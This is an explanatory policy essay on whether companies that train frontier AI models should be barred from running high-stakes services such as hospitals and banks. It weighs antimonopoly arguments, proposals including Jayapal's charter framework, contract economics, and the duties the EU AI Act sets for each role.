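# Should frontier AI developers be structurally separated from high-stakes deployers?

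## Developers, deployers and degrees of separation

Structural separation is a form of economic regulation that limits which businesses one company may own or run together. Conduct rules instead govern how a company behaves, without limiting what it owns. Governments have imposed separation on banks, electricity companies and railways. Some people now want it for artificial intelligence, and most of their proposals would separate cloud computing from AI models, or models from consumer platforms. A less familiar option, further down the supply chain, is to separate the companies that train the most capable models from the organisations that use them where mistakes can do serious harm, such as hospitals, banks and power grid operators.

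A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a *developer* is a company that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a model in its own operations to make or carry out decisions. A bank that grades loan applications with a model's help is a deployer, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not. A *high-stakes setting* is a use in which failure can kill or injure people, ruin them financially or interrupt an essential service. The term describes the particular use, so a hospital that plans its canteen menus with a model is a deployer but not in a high-stakes setting.

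Developer and deployer are roles, and one company can fill both. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, describe OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer at once. Starting from 36 model providers, they used an automated search to collect more than 13,000 public documents and identify about 9,700 linked organisations. They call an organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies something that makes the other's AI work possible, so the same firm can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. The links can also form loops, as when user data goes back into training. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the large model companies where the search began, so it is a better guide to OpenAI's suppliers and customers than to what happens inside a hospital at the far end of the chain.

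### From training to a decision

Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to read nurses' notes and test results for early signs of sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection that can kill within hours.

The chain begins when a developer gathers a vast body of text and other data and trains a model to predict it. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Chip designers such as NVIDIA and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services supply the computing power. The result is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The hospital has no part in this process and usually cannot find out what data the developer used.

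The weights then have to run on someone's servers, which is called hosting. The developer may host the model itself or let a cloud company do it, and the hospital's software sends each question over the internet and gets an answer back. Within the limits of contracts and privacy law, the host controls who may use the model, which version runs and how long records of the exchanges are kept. The host can also withdraw an old version, and the hospital must then retest its alarm on the new one. With an open-weight model, the developer instead publishes the weights, so the hospital can run the model on its own machines. The developer loses most of its practical control once the weights are published.

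A general-purpose model has textbook information about sepsis but none about this hospital. Someone has to adapt it, either by fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training on chosen examples) or by writing standing instructions and attaching the hospital's treatment guidelines. The adapter is often a software company that sells the same sepsis product to many hospitals. It decides what the model should look for and how the model should report what it finds. The developer keeps some control through its terms of use and the kinds of fine-tuning it permits.

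The next step is integration. Engineers connect the model to patient records and bedside monitors, choose which data reach it, and decide whether it may only display a warning or may also order a blood test. They also set the alarm threshold, which can matter as much as the choice of model. In a group of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, a model with a low threshold might catch 18 cases but raise 200 false alarms, so that only about one alarm in twelve is real and tired nurses start to ignore them. With a high threshold, the same model might raise just 30 false alarms but catch only 12 cases, leaving eight patients without a warning.

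Finally, a doctor reads the warning and decides whether to give antibiotics. The hospital employs the doctor, is responsible for the ward and decides whether a clinician must confirm what the model proposes. If the hospital lets the software order tests by itself, the people who set up the system effectively make much of the decision, so it matters whom they work for.

### Selling, embedding and running

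In the simplest arrangement, the developer only sells access to the model. It controls training and perhaps hosting, and the hospital or its software supplier employs the people who handle the rest. More than a million businesses had adopted OpenAI's products in this way or a similar one by May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). But many customers struggle to do anything useful with that access. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* describes getting companies to use the tools profitably as harder than building them, and reports that both developers are pushing into finance and health care to expand sales.

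Developers have responded by sending forward deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation to build and run AI systems there. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) traces the role to the data-analysis company Palantir, which until 2016 employed more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers. The engineers alternate between the customer's team and their employer's product team, so each team learns from the other. *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026) found that such engineers in Singapore typically work in banks, hospitals, ports or factories.

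赵 reports in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on a tool to analyse credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed them another way to build it, using AI agents whose only task was to check the output of other agents, and the tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. The bank still decides who gets a loan, but OpenAI's engineer shaped the system that advises it, including the part that catches errors. BBVA is also an investor in OpenAI's deployment business, which is some reason to treat the reported improvement with caution.

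That business is the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI announced on 11 May 2026 and which it majority-owns and controls. The venture started with more than $4 billion and has nineteen investment firms, consultancies and system integrators as partners. Its purchase of a consulting firm, Tomoro, was to bring it about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. OpenAI says that in a typical project, the engineers first look for where AI could add most value, pick a few workflows with the customer's managers, and then design, build, test and deploy the systems from inside the organisation. They connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. In the sepsis example, this work would cover both adaptation and integration. By July the company was buying a second firm, Northslope, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, and the deal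 took its engineers into the hundreds.

Anthropic took a similar step a week before OpenAI, with a smaller stake. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) lists community banks and regional health systems among the customers that lack the staff to build such systems alone. In its example, engineers would work with clinicians at a network of physician practices to build tools for documentation, medical coding, compliance reviews and prior authorisations (the approvals that insurers require before some treatments). Most of this is paperwork, but a mistake in a prior authorisation can delay a patient's care. The firm was named Ode with Anthropic in July, when Hellman & Friedman (2026) described its core as engineers from Anthropic and the team of an acquired company, Fractional AI. According to Wall Street Journal figures cited by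 Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the firm has about 160 engineers, and its three lead partners, including Anthropic, each invested around $300 million of the $1.5 billion total. If ownership is proportional to investment, Anthropic holds roughly a fifth.

Both ventures embed engineers, but neither runs a bank or treats patients. That distinction can weaken in practice. According to the joint announcement from Goldman Sachs (2026), the Anthropic-backed firm designs, builds and maintains systems, and a hospital that cannot maintain its own alarm depends on whoever can. Still, the customer keeps the formal authority to decide and can in principle dismiss the engineers.

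A developer that runs the service itself removes that second organisation. Anthropic has begun to do this in drug development. On 27 October 2026 it announced that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a biotechnology company whose one full-time employee had used Anthropic's model Claude to coordinate experiments across 11 contract laboratories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026) puts the time from idea to first mouse results at under 18 months. The purchase took place in July, according to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), and Mithril's two programmes, both for rare muscular dystrophies, became Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes. In one of them, four of eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026)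 had already reported in September that Anthropic was setting up its own laboratory.

龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* that human trials could start at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Until then, a failed experiment harms no patient. But Anthropic is already in the unusual commercial position of supplying drug companies while becoming one. Its scientists work with six outside organisations that develop medicines, including the large drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, according to Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). Anthropic intends to pursue diseases that the industry considers unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*, so direct rivalry should stay small for now.

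Alphabet has gone much further. It owns Google, which trains the Gemini models, and is the majority owner of Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. Waymo's software makes driving decisions on public roads, and a bad one can kill. Waymo deploys this software itself, without an intermediary like the hospital that stands between a model and a patient. However, it uses its own specialised driving system rather than simply using Gemini to drive, so the two businesses are linked more by ownership than by product.

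### Degrees of separation

A government that wanted to loosen such ties could choose among several rules, from a bookkeeping duty to an outright ban.

The mildest rule requires separate accounts. The owner keeps both businesses and may run them with the same managers, staff and data. It only has to record what each business costs and what one charges the other. Alphabet could go on as before, provided it recorded what Waymo paid for Google's computing power and models. A regulator could then see whether one business subsidised the other, or whether outside customers paid more than the sister company for the same thing.

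Under functional separation, one owner still holds both businesses and collects their profits, but each business must have its own management, staff, information and accounts. This would hit the new deployment ventures hard, because their selling point is closeness to the developer. OpenAI calls its deployment company both a "standalone business unit" and "an extension of OpenAI" that keeps customers connected to its research teams. It is also temporarily lending the company some of its own engineers, as 赵 notes. The Anthropic-backed firm's engineers are to work closely with Anthropic's research and product teams, according to Goldman Sachs. Under functional separation, the parent could still own such a firm, but could not staff it with people from its research teams or tell it about the next model before telling other customers.

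Ring-fencing places the protected activity in its own legal entity, with its own capital and board, inside the larger group. The owner can keep all the shares and take dividends when the entity has money to spare, but cannot drain it to cover losses elsewhere. The main purpose is to keep the activity running, so that if a developer that owned a chain of clinics went bankrupt, the clinics could stay open. Ring-fencing does less to limit information sharing. Unless the rule also banned it, the clinics could keep sharing records and plans with the developer, subject to privacy law. Setting up a separate company does not by itself create a ring-fence. The OpenAI Deployment Company has its own investors and money, but OpenAI controls it, and a ring-fence would have to restrict how OpenAI used that control.

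Ownership separation is the strictest way to divide two businesses because it bars them from sharing an owner. Alphabet would have to give up either Waymo or Google's models. A developer could still sell its model to a hospital on ordinary commercial terms, and the hospital could still hire the developer's engineers for a project unless the rule forbade that too. Much would depend on how large a stake counts as ownership. A ban on controlling stakes would cover the OpenAI Deployment Company but probably not Ode, while a ban on any stake would cover both. Neither ban would apply to these companies unless the law treated a firm of embedded engineers as a deployer.

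A line-of-business restriction bars a company from entering listed industries, whether by buying a firm, founding one or running a service under contract. It is stricter than an ownership rule because it covers contracts, and a developer can operate a hospital's triage desk without owning shares in the hospital. But it leaves every unlisted industry open, which makes it looser in that respect. A developer banned from running hospitals and banks could still buy a company like Mithril if the list left out pharmaceuticals, and it could still sell models to hospitals and banks.

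## The case for separation

Most of the case for splitting up AI companies comes from antimonopoly thinkers, who want governments to shape markets in advance instead of waiting for a dominant firm to break competition law. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) give the fullest version in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They describe the industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, the application ChatGPT used the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia. A hospital's sepsis alarm would also be an application, but the hospital itself is not part of the stack.

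In 2024 a handful of firms controlled the lower layers. Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 95% of the market for AI graphics chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud. New applications, by contrast, seemed to appear every day. Narechania and Sitaraman fear that the owners of the layers with few firms will use them to take over the more competitive ones, so their main proposal is to separate cloud computing from everything above it. Most of their reasons are also relevant to a developer that runs a hospital.

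### Conflicts of interest

Narechania and Sitaraman's main historical example is the railways. A railroad that owned a coal mine had a reason to give its own coal the best trains and leave a rival's coal waiting in the yard. The Hepburn Act of 1906 therefore barred American railroads from carrying the goods of any company in which they held a stake, with an exception for one commodity. Narechania and Sitaraman refer readers to *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, for a general theory of such rules.

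The conflict of interest in this example is commercial, because a company that supplies its rivals is tempted to favour itself. A developer that ran hospitals would have that conflict and a second one over how much to admit about safety problems.

Suppose a hospital discovers that its AI alarm misses sepsis in patients who take a common heart drug. An independent hospital can tell the developer, warn other hospitals and threaten to switch to another model. If the developer owns the hospital, the discovery threatens the model's sales to every other customer, and the doctors who found the problem work for the company that would lose the money. Without lying, a manager can delay or dismiss the finding by asking for another round of tests, blaming the nurses' notes or deciding that 40 patients are too few to prove anything. Independent hospitals also have reasons to keep quiet about mistakes,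 such as the fear of lawsuits, so the premise of this argument is only that common ownership adds another.

This second conflict extends the antimonopoly argument, but Narechania and Sitaraman don't give it as a reason for separation. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, comes closer to making this argument. In her Capitol Forum op-ed, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she argues that the profit motive drives AI's risks, and she describes a 19-year-old who died after, by her account, ChatGPT gave him false medical information about drugs. But she wants separation for other reasons, which are to keep AI out of the internet platforms that everyone uses and to stop companies from training it on data that those platforms collect by tracking people.

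Rep. Pramila Jayapal proposes internal checks to address the conflict inside the company. Each AI company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). These checks would reduce the need for separation if they worked, but they could fail if the safety officer gave in to the sales department.

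### Starving rival operators

A company that controls something its rivals need can refuse to sell it, charge too much for it or supply a worse version. Economists call this foreclosure. Narechania and Sitaraman give an example from internet search. Some smaller search engines license data from Microsoft, and when some of them tried to train their own AI models on that data, Microsoft threatened to cut them off for breaking its terms of use.

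A supplier can also copy its customers' products. A cloud company is well placed to see which products succeed and then build its own versions, and several firms have accused Amazon Web Services of doing this. In 2019 Amazon released a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database that others had developed. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that an AI developer could likewise take the best features of an application that someone else built on its model. Venture capitalists speak of a "kill zone" around dominant companies, where they prefer not to invest because they expect the dominant firm to copy a successful start-up or buy it early. The damage is hard to measure because much of it consists of companies that nobody founded.

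Data can widen the gap between a developer that also deploys its models and its rivals. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (Von Thun and Hanley, 2024), a report from the Open Markets Institute, describes a feedback loop in which a popular AI service records how people use it, the developer uses those records to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. A developer that owned hospitals would get more valuable data than chat logs, because its doctors would go on to confirm or rule out sepsis and it would learn which warnings were right. A rival developer or hospital group could match that only by both training models and owning hospitals.

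Drug development already has the structure that worries advocates of separation, because Anthropic supplies drug companies and also runs its own drug programmes. Their argument can hold even if Anthropic is treating everyone fairly today. It requires only that Anthropic could give its own scientists a new model some months before Bristol Myers Squibb got it, and that outsiders would struggle to notice.

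How much harm a developer could do this way depends on how easily its customers can leave. Sitaraman's later essay *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* calls the model layer more competitive than chips or cloud computing, and names OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic among the leaders. A hospital that gets poor service from one of them can switch to another, although it would have to adapt its alarm and test it again. The premise is therefore weaker for models than for cloud computing, where it began. It is strongest for a customer that has built years of work around one developer's model and cannot realistically start over.

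### Too much private power

The third premise is political as well as economic. Von Thun and Hanley warn that a tiny number of corporations could shape and control AI while other businesses, workers and consumers lose out. Sitaraman adds that powerful firms lobby against regulation and redistribution, which keeps voters from getting the policies they want. He and Narechania also worry that if most people get their news and answers through a few models, the owners of those models can influence what a country talks about.

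The two also discuss harm to patients and soldiers. They imagine a single model, trained on flawed data, that makes certain medical diagnoses across a whole country. Its answers look plausible, so doctors everywhere make the same mistake. Regulators or competing products might catch the error in normal times, but the result could be catastrophic in a pandemic if only one firm could deploy such a model quickly. They fear something similar if the armed forces rely on one model to design equipment or respond to attacks automatically.

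Two more of their examples involve weak competition in the application itself. A company whose cancer-detection software dominates the market because it has data that nobody else has can raise its price and spend less on making the software accurate. A police force may be stuck with a biased facial recognition program because the integrated company that sells it has driven out the alternatives.

These examples from high-stakes settings are the closest the article comes to discussing who should operate AI there. But most of the danger comes from having too few suppliers. If every hospital in a country bought its diagnostic model from one developer, a flaw in the model would reach every hospital even if the developer owned none of them. Forcing a developer to sell its hospitals would not create a second model. It could help indirectly if independent hospitals shopped around, giving new developers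 a market.

Advocates of separation could add that owning both the model and the service gives a developer power to resist a shutdown order. If a government wants to turn off a model it finds dangerous, a developer that also runs emergency rooms can reply that the order would close them. The developer also controls the staff and records needed to disprove that claim. An independent hospital might depend just as heavily on the model, but it has strong reason to help the government find a replacement.

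### A rule that is easier to police

For Narechania and Sitaraman, perhaps the most important advantage of separation is that a regulator can tell whether a company has obeyed the rule by checking whether it is in the forbidden business.

Supporters of separation compare it with a non-discrimination rule, which would let a company keep both businesses but require it to treat outside customers as well as its own. To enforce such a rule for hospitals, an inspector would have to check whether the developer's own hospitals got new versions of the model first, faster answers at busy times, or better engineers, and if so, whether there was a good technical reason. The inspector would need the developer's internal records and enough expertise to understand them. The alternative is to wait for other hospitals to complain, but they may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. With ownership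 separation, the inspector would mainly have to find out who owns the hospital.

For the same reason, they do not want to rely on ordinary antitrust cases, which come after the harm, deal with one company's conduct at a time and can spend years in court. Judges, they say, have also narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past forty years. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's office similarly argues in a release, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), that AI harms in general can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop them, and that fines neither repair the damage nor do much to prevent the next case.

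Narechania and Sitaraman do not think separation is enough by itself. They would often combine it with equal-access rules, because a separated supplier can still choose its customers and charge some of them prohibitive prices. They call structural rules a complement to conduct rules on problems such as bias, which they do not promise more competition would solve. They accept that integration can bring real technical benefits, for example between chips and cloud computing. Regulators convinced by those benefits could leave chips and cloud together and separate both from the layers above them. But they think a company will offer technical reasons for integration whether or not those are its real reasons.

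Von Thun and Hanley would take the opposite order, first requiring dominant firms to supply essential inputs such as computing power without discrimination, then adding structural separation "where necessary". This is a weaker commitment to separation, though their report also calls for breaking up existing concentrations of power across the AI industry.

### Jayapal's charter framework

Jayapal released the most detailed political proposal, the National AI Charter Act, on 1 October 2026. Despite its name, it is a legislative framework, not an introduced bill. It borrows from the charters that American banks must hold, and would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Every company would have to seek approval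 again after ten years, and could be shut down if it broke the terms of its charter.

Broadband Breakfast gives the fullest account of the structural terms:

- A company may own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal's aim is to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them.
- A chartered AI company may not take part in search or social media.
- It may not own businesses in sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.
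- Interlocking executive boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals are forbidden.
- A company that uses its dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users can face a separation order.

The first term would affect Amazon, a large employer with its headquarters in Seattle, in Jayapal's own district. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, both rents out computing power and sells AI models, including Amazon's own. Jayapal confirmed on 1 December that the division would have to keep one of these businesses and sell the other (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). The rules would apply to Google in several ways, since it owns a cloud business, a search engine and the Gemini models.

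For high-stakes settings, the ban on owning businesses in named sectors matters more. It would probably force Anthropic to give up its drug company, Mithril, and it would stop OpenAI from buying a bank. But as Broadband Breakfast reports it, the ban covers only ownership, so it is narrower than a full line-of-business restriction. OpenAI might still be able to run a bank's loan desk for a fee. Its engineers could probably keep building credit tools inside BBVA, although the ban on cross-equity stakes might force the bank to sell its share in OpenAI's deployment business. These effects are uncertain because the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its limits would apply to particular corporate structures.

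Other parts of the framework deal with dangerous uses directly. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Companies would have to build in an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could order. Jayapal also says in her op-ed that the charter would stop AI from denying or delaying people's access to healthcare, housing or public benefits. These are conduct rules, so a hospital's AI would face the same limit on denying care whether the hospital belonged to a developer, a charity or the state.

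### Which boundary each proposal draws

Two other proposals set the boundary elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, lists options in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. Governments could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (the general-purpose models that others build on), make large technology firms sell their cloud businesses, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. They could also keep foundation model companies out of "other markets related to AI". Of all these proposals, this last option comes closest to a general split between developers and operators. The quoted phrase could cover every business that AI transforms, including hospitals, or only AI products such as chatbots and coding tools.

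Abdul El-Sayed's US Senate campaign was more concerned with who owns the developers. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up their controlling interests in frontier AI developers within a fixed period. It would also have the public appoint or elect a majority of each frontier company's board.

| Proposal | What it would separate | Could a developer still own a hospital? |
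|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Mainly cloud computing from models and applications | Yes |
| Sitaraman | Each layer of the AI stack from the others | Probably, unless a hospital counts as an "application" |
| Khan | Platforms from commerce | Probably, unless a model counts as a platform |
| AI Now Institute | Several options, including model companies from "other markets related to AI" | Perhaps not, under that option |
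| Von Thun and Hanley | Dominant suppliers of inputs such as computing power from businesses that use them, where necessary | Probably |
| Jayapal | AI infrastructure from AI systems, and AI companies from search, social media and sectors including retail, banking and pharmaceuticals | Yes, unless healthcare is among the sectors |
| Abdul for Senate | Frontier developers from the largest technology platforms | Yes |

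None of these proposals sets a general rule against developers operating their own frontier models where failure could do serious harm. Jayapal's bans on owning banks and drug companies come closest, but her list also includes retail, where software errors rarely kill anyone. A list drawn up for safety would probably start with hospitals, power grids and weapons. Hers makes more sense as a way to stop AI companies from building empires, which is how she describes its purpose.

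## The case for letting developers operate under rules for each role

Opponents of separation make two arguments, which often appear together but do not depend on each other. The first is that integration improves the work, because a company that both trains a model and runs it in a hospital will do the job better than two companies joined by a contract. The second is that ownership matters little if the law places duties on both whoever trains the model and whoever uses it to treat patients, so a ban is unnecessary.

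### Gaps in the contract

The economic case for integration starts with the fact that contracts cannot anticipate every change. A hospital and a developer could sign a five-year contract for a sepsis alarm that fixed the price, the response time and the share of cases the alarm had to detect, but they could not list every way the model, the hospital's records or medical practice might change in that time. If a new blood test for sepsis came out in the second year, the developer might ask for more money to make the alarm use the results, and the hospital might insist that the original price covered the work.

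*The Vertical Integration of Production* (Williamson, 1971) argues that such gaps are a large part of why companies buy their suppliers. A single contract would work as well as a merger if nothing changed, but when a product is complex and needs regular redesign, each change gives the two sides something to haggle over. Buyers then save up changes and request them together to hide how much each one is worth to them, and some changes never happen. Shorter contracts would let both sides adjust more often, but the supplier that wins the first contract learns things about the customer that its rivals don't know, so the next round has fewer serious bidders. A company that owns its supplier can tell both teams to make the change.

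People still look after their own interests after their companies merge, which raises the question of what a merger changes. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) answers it by defining ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book and then wants more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do one.

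Grossman and Hart's model has two managers and two dates. At the first date, each manager makes investments in the relationship, such as effort, that no court could check. At the second, someone decides how to use each firm's assets. Manager *i* receives a benefit B*ᵢ*[a*ᵢ*, φ*ᵢ*(q₁, q₂)], where a*ᵢ* is that manager's investment and q₁ and q₂ are the decisions about the two firms' assets. No contract can fix any of these in advance, so the managers can agree only on who will own what, and therefore on who will choose q₁ and q₂. Grossman and Hart assume that the managers can bargain freely at the second date, so they always reach the efficient decision. But the owner gets more of the gain, and each manager knows this when deciding how much to invest.

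Suppose a developer could spend $6 million adapting its model to one hospital. The adaptation would save $10 million, but only if the hospital later changed its nurses' routine in a way the contract did not cover. By then the developer has spent its money, so the hospital can hold out for half of the saving. The developer expects to get back only $5 million, so it never starts, and the net gain of $4 million is lost. If the developer owned the hospital, it could order the change and keep the whole $10 million.

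But the same logic also counts against the purchase. A head nurse who might have spent months working out a better response to the alarm will probably try less hard if the developer can overrule her and take the credit. The developer cannot reliably promise to interfere only when that would help, because it would buy the hospital in order to decide things nobody could specify in advance. For Grossman and Hart, a purchase makes sense only if control improves the buyer's work by more than the loss of control damages the seller's. In *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, Antràs later surveyed applications of the theory to international trade and called the evidence for it suggestive.

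Williamson also conceded that buying from an outside supplier was generally better where markets worked well, and that integration could sometimes harm competition. He added that two divisions gain little from having the same owner if each pursues its own profit. If he was right, functional separation would give up many of the benefits of integration even though it leaves ownership unchanged.

### Closeness to the model

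OpenAI makes a more practical argument for its deployment company, calling the connection between the venture's engineers and OpenAI's researchers "a major advantage" for customers. The engineers can build for the abilities OpenAI expects in its next models, so that a customer's system improves when a new model arrives. The venture's investment and consulting partners also sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and OpenAI expects to carry lessons from one deployment to the next.

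This could help patients. Suppose the sepsis alarm starts to miss more cases after an update. The fault might be in the new model, the format of the laboratory's results or the alarm threshold. Finding it takes both patient records, which an independent hospital has, and detailed knowledge of the model, which only the developer is likely to have. A company that ran the hospital and developed the model could test the old and new versions on last month's records, find the fault, correct it in whichever part was easiest to change and then warn its other customers.

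OpenAI's announcement is a sales pitch, though, and gives no figures on whether systems built by its own engineers fail less often. The benefit it describes comes from working closely with customers, which OpenAI does by sending engineers to customers it does not own. That is a good reason not to ban embedded engineers, but a weaker reason to let a developer own a hospital.

The benefit of ownership depends partly on who can get the data. Williamson thought that an owner had better access to information about what had gone wrong. Grossman and Hart instead assumed that any audit a parent company can make of its subsidiary is also possible between separate companies, although the contract might leave out the right to audit. On their assumption, an independent hospital could agree to tell the developer which alarms had been correct, within the limits of privacy law, so much of the learning would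 survive a separation.

Integration might also leave one organisation responsible when something goes wrong, instead of a hospital that blames the model and a developer that blames the hospital's settings. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) theorise that responsibility stays in one place, even when the technology comes in separable parts, if an output is hard to check or responsibility is hard to hand over. They use clinical decision support as one illustration. But the responsible organisation may be the buyer, whichever supplier's model it used, so a hospital could be responsible for a decision without belonging to a developer.

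Supporters of integration also worry that a ban would keep out useful competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made this argument to the US Justice Department about a different boundary, between large technology platforms and AI. It conceded that the platforms' data should give them an advantage, but noted that Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI and were still losing to it. In April 2023, ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. ICLE concluded that restricting the platforms would mostly protect the AI companies that were already ahead.

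These figures are a problem for Von Thun and Hanley's feedback loop, in which the company with the most user data keeps pulling ahead. But the figures are old, and Google has since become one of the leading developers. ICLE could see Google's rise as welcome competition for OpenAI, while ICLE's critics could see it as proof that a very large company can buy its way into a new market. A developer that opened clinics would similarly give existing hospital groups new competition, and it might charge less because it would avoid a double markup (two companies with market power each adding a profit margin). The analogy is loose, because a patient with sepsis can't switch hospitals the way a user can switch chatbots.

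### Duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for each role without regulating ownership. Under the Act, a *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For the sepsis alarm, the developer of the underlying model is the model's provider, the software company that sells the finished alarm is the alarm's provider, and the hospital is the alarm's deployer. One company can hold all three roles, and would then have the duties of each.

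*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lists what a deployer of a high-risk system must do. The hospital would have to follow the alarm's instructions and assign people with the training and authority to oversee it. It would have to check that any patient data it controlled suited the alarm's purpose, and keep the alarm's automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital had reason to think the alarm presented a risk, it would have to tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the alarm.

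Roles can change when someone adapts a system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* makes a deployer a provider if it uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as a hospital using an ordinary chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first. The original provider is then no longer responsible as the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since an amendment in July 2026, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes.

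The duty to help has a large exception, which applies when the original provider has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 separately requires a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access it will provide. But this brings back Williamson's problem, since the two companies have to foresee what they will need to tell each other.

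Articles 25 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on how to divide responsibilities along the chain.

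Rules for the models themselves are further along. According to the AI Act Service Desk, providers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. So the Commission can already act against the developer of a dangerous model, but nobody can say from experience whether the Act's duties for hospitals and banks work.

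Even this law takes some account of ownership. When one corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the amending regulation gives the AI Office sole supervision of that system, including its use by deployers within the group. National authorities still supervise independent deployers, as well as some systems in sectors with their own specialised supervisors. A supporter of role-based duties could see this as an alternative to separation, because the company keeps both businesses and one regulator can examine both.

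### Certifying or regulating the company

American proposals rely less on rules for each use. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards. These organisations would certify developers that met the standards and audit them once a year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) arising from other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier found that it had stopped complying.

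Ball wants several certifiers to compete, which creates a risk that developers will all choose the most lenient one. To counter this, he would let the commission revoke the licence of any certifier it found negligent, and every developer that certifier had approved would lose its protection at once. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. If OpenAI were certified and sold a model to a hospital, it would be protected from a tort claim when a criminal misused the model there. But ordinary law would apply if OpenAI ran the hospital's triage desk itself and injured a patient. This would give developers a mild incentive to sell models and let others operate them, although Ball does not propose to keep developers out of any industry. His scheme excludes self-driving cars and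 robots, which he thinks existing law can handle, so it would not cover Waymo's taxis.

Ball also accepts that conflicts of interest can require structural rules, but he applies those rules to the certifiers. They would probably need to hire people from the AI industry, some of whom would have a financial stake in the companies they inspected. He suggests making these hires sell such investments, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the share of staff with an industry background.

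In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan address the related problem of which companies a safety law should cover. (The two American proposals share an author, so they are not independent support for each other.) Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole, such as any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. A law that covers only models above a certain amount of training computation could miss dangerous ones. For instance, OpenAI's small o1-mini could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a prominent Californian bill.

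Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticize laws that regulate each use of AI, including the EU's. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that contributed to important decisions about people. They argue that the bill defined these decisions so broadly that a small business might have had to write both documents before advertising a job on social media. Supporters of duties therefore disagree about which ones to impose, and the American proposals try to avoid burdens like the Europeans' detailed list for deployers.

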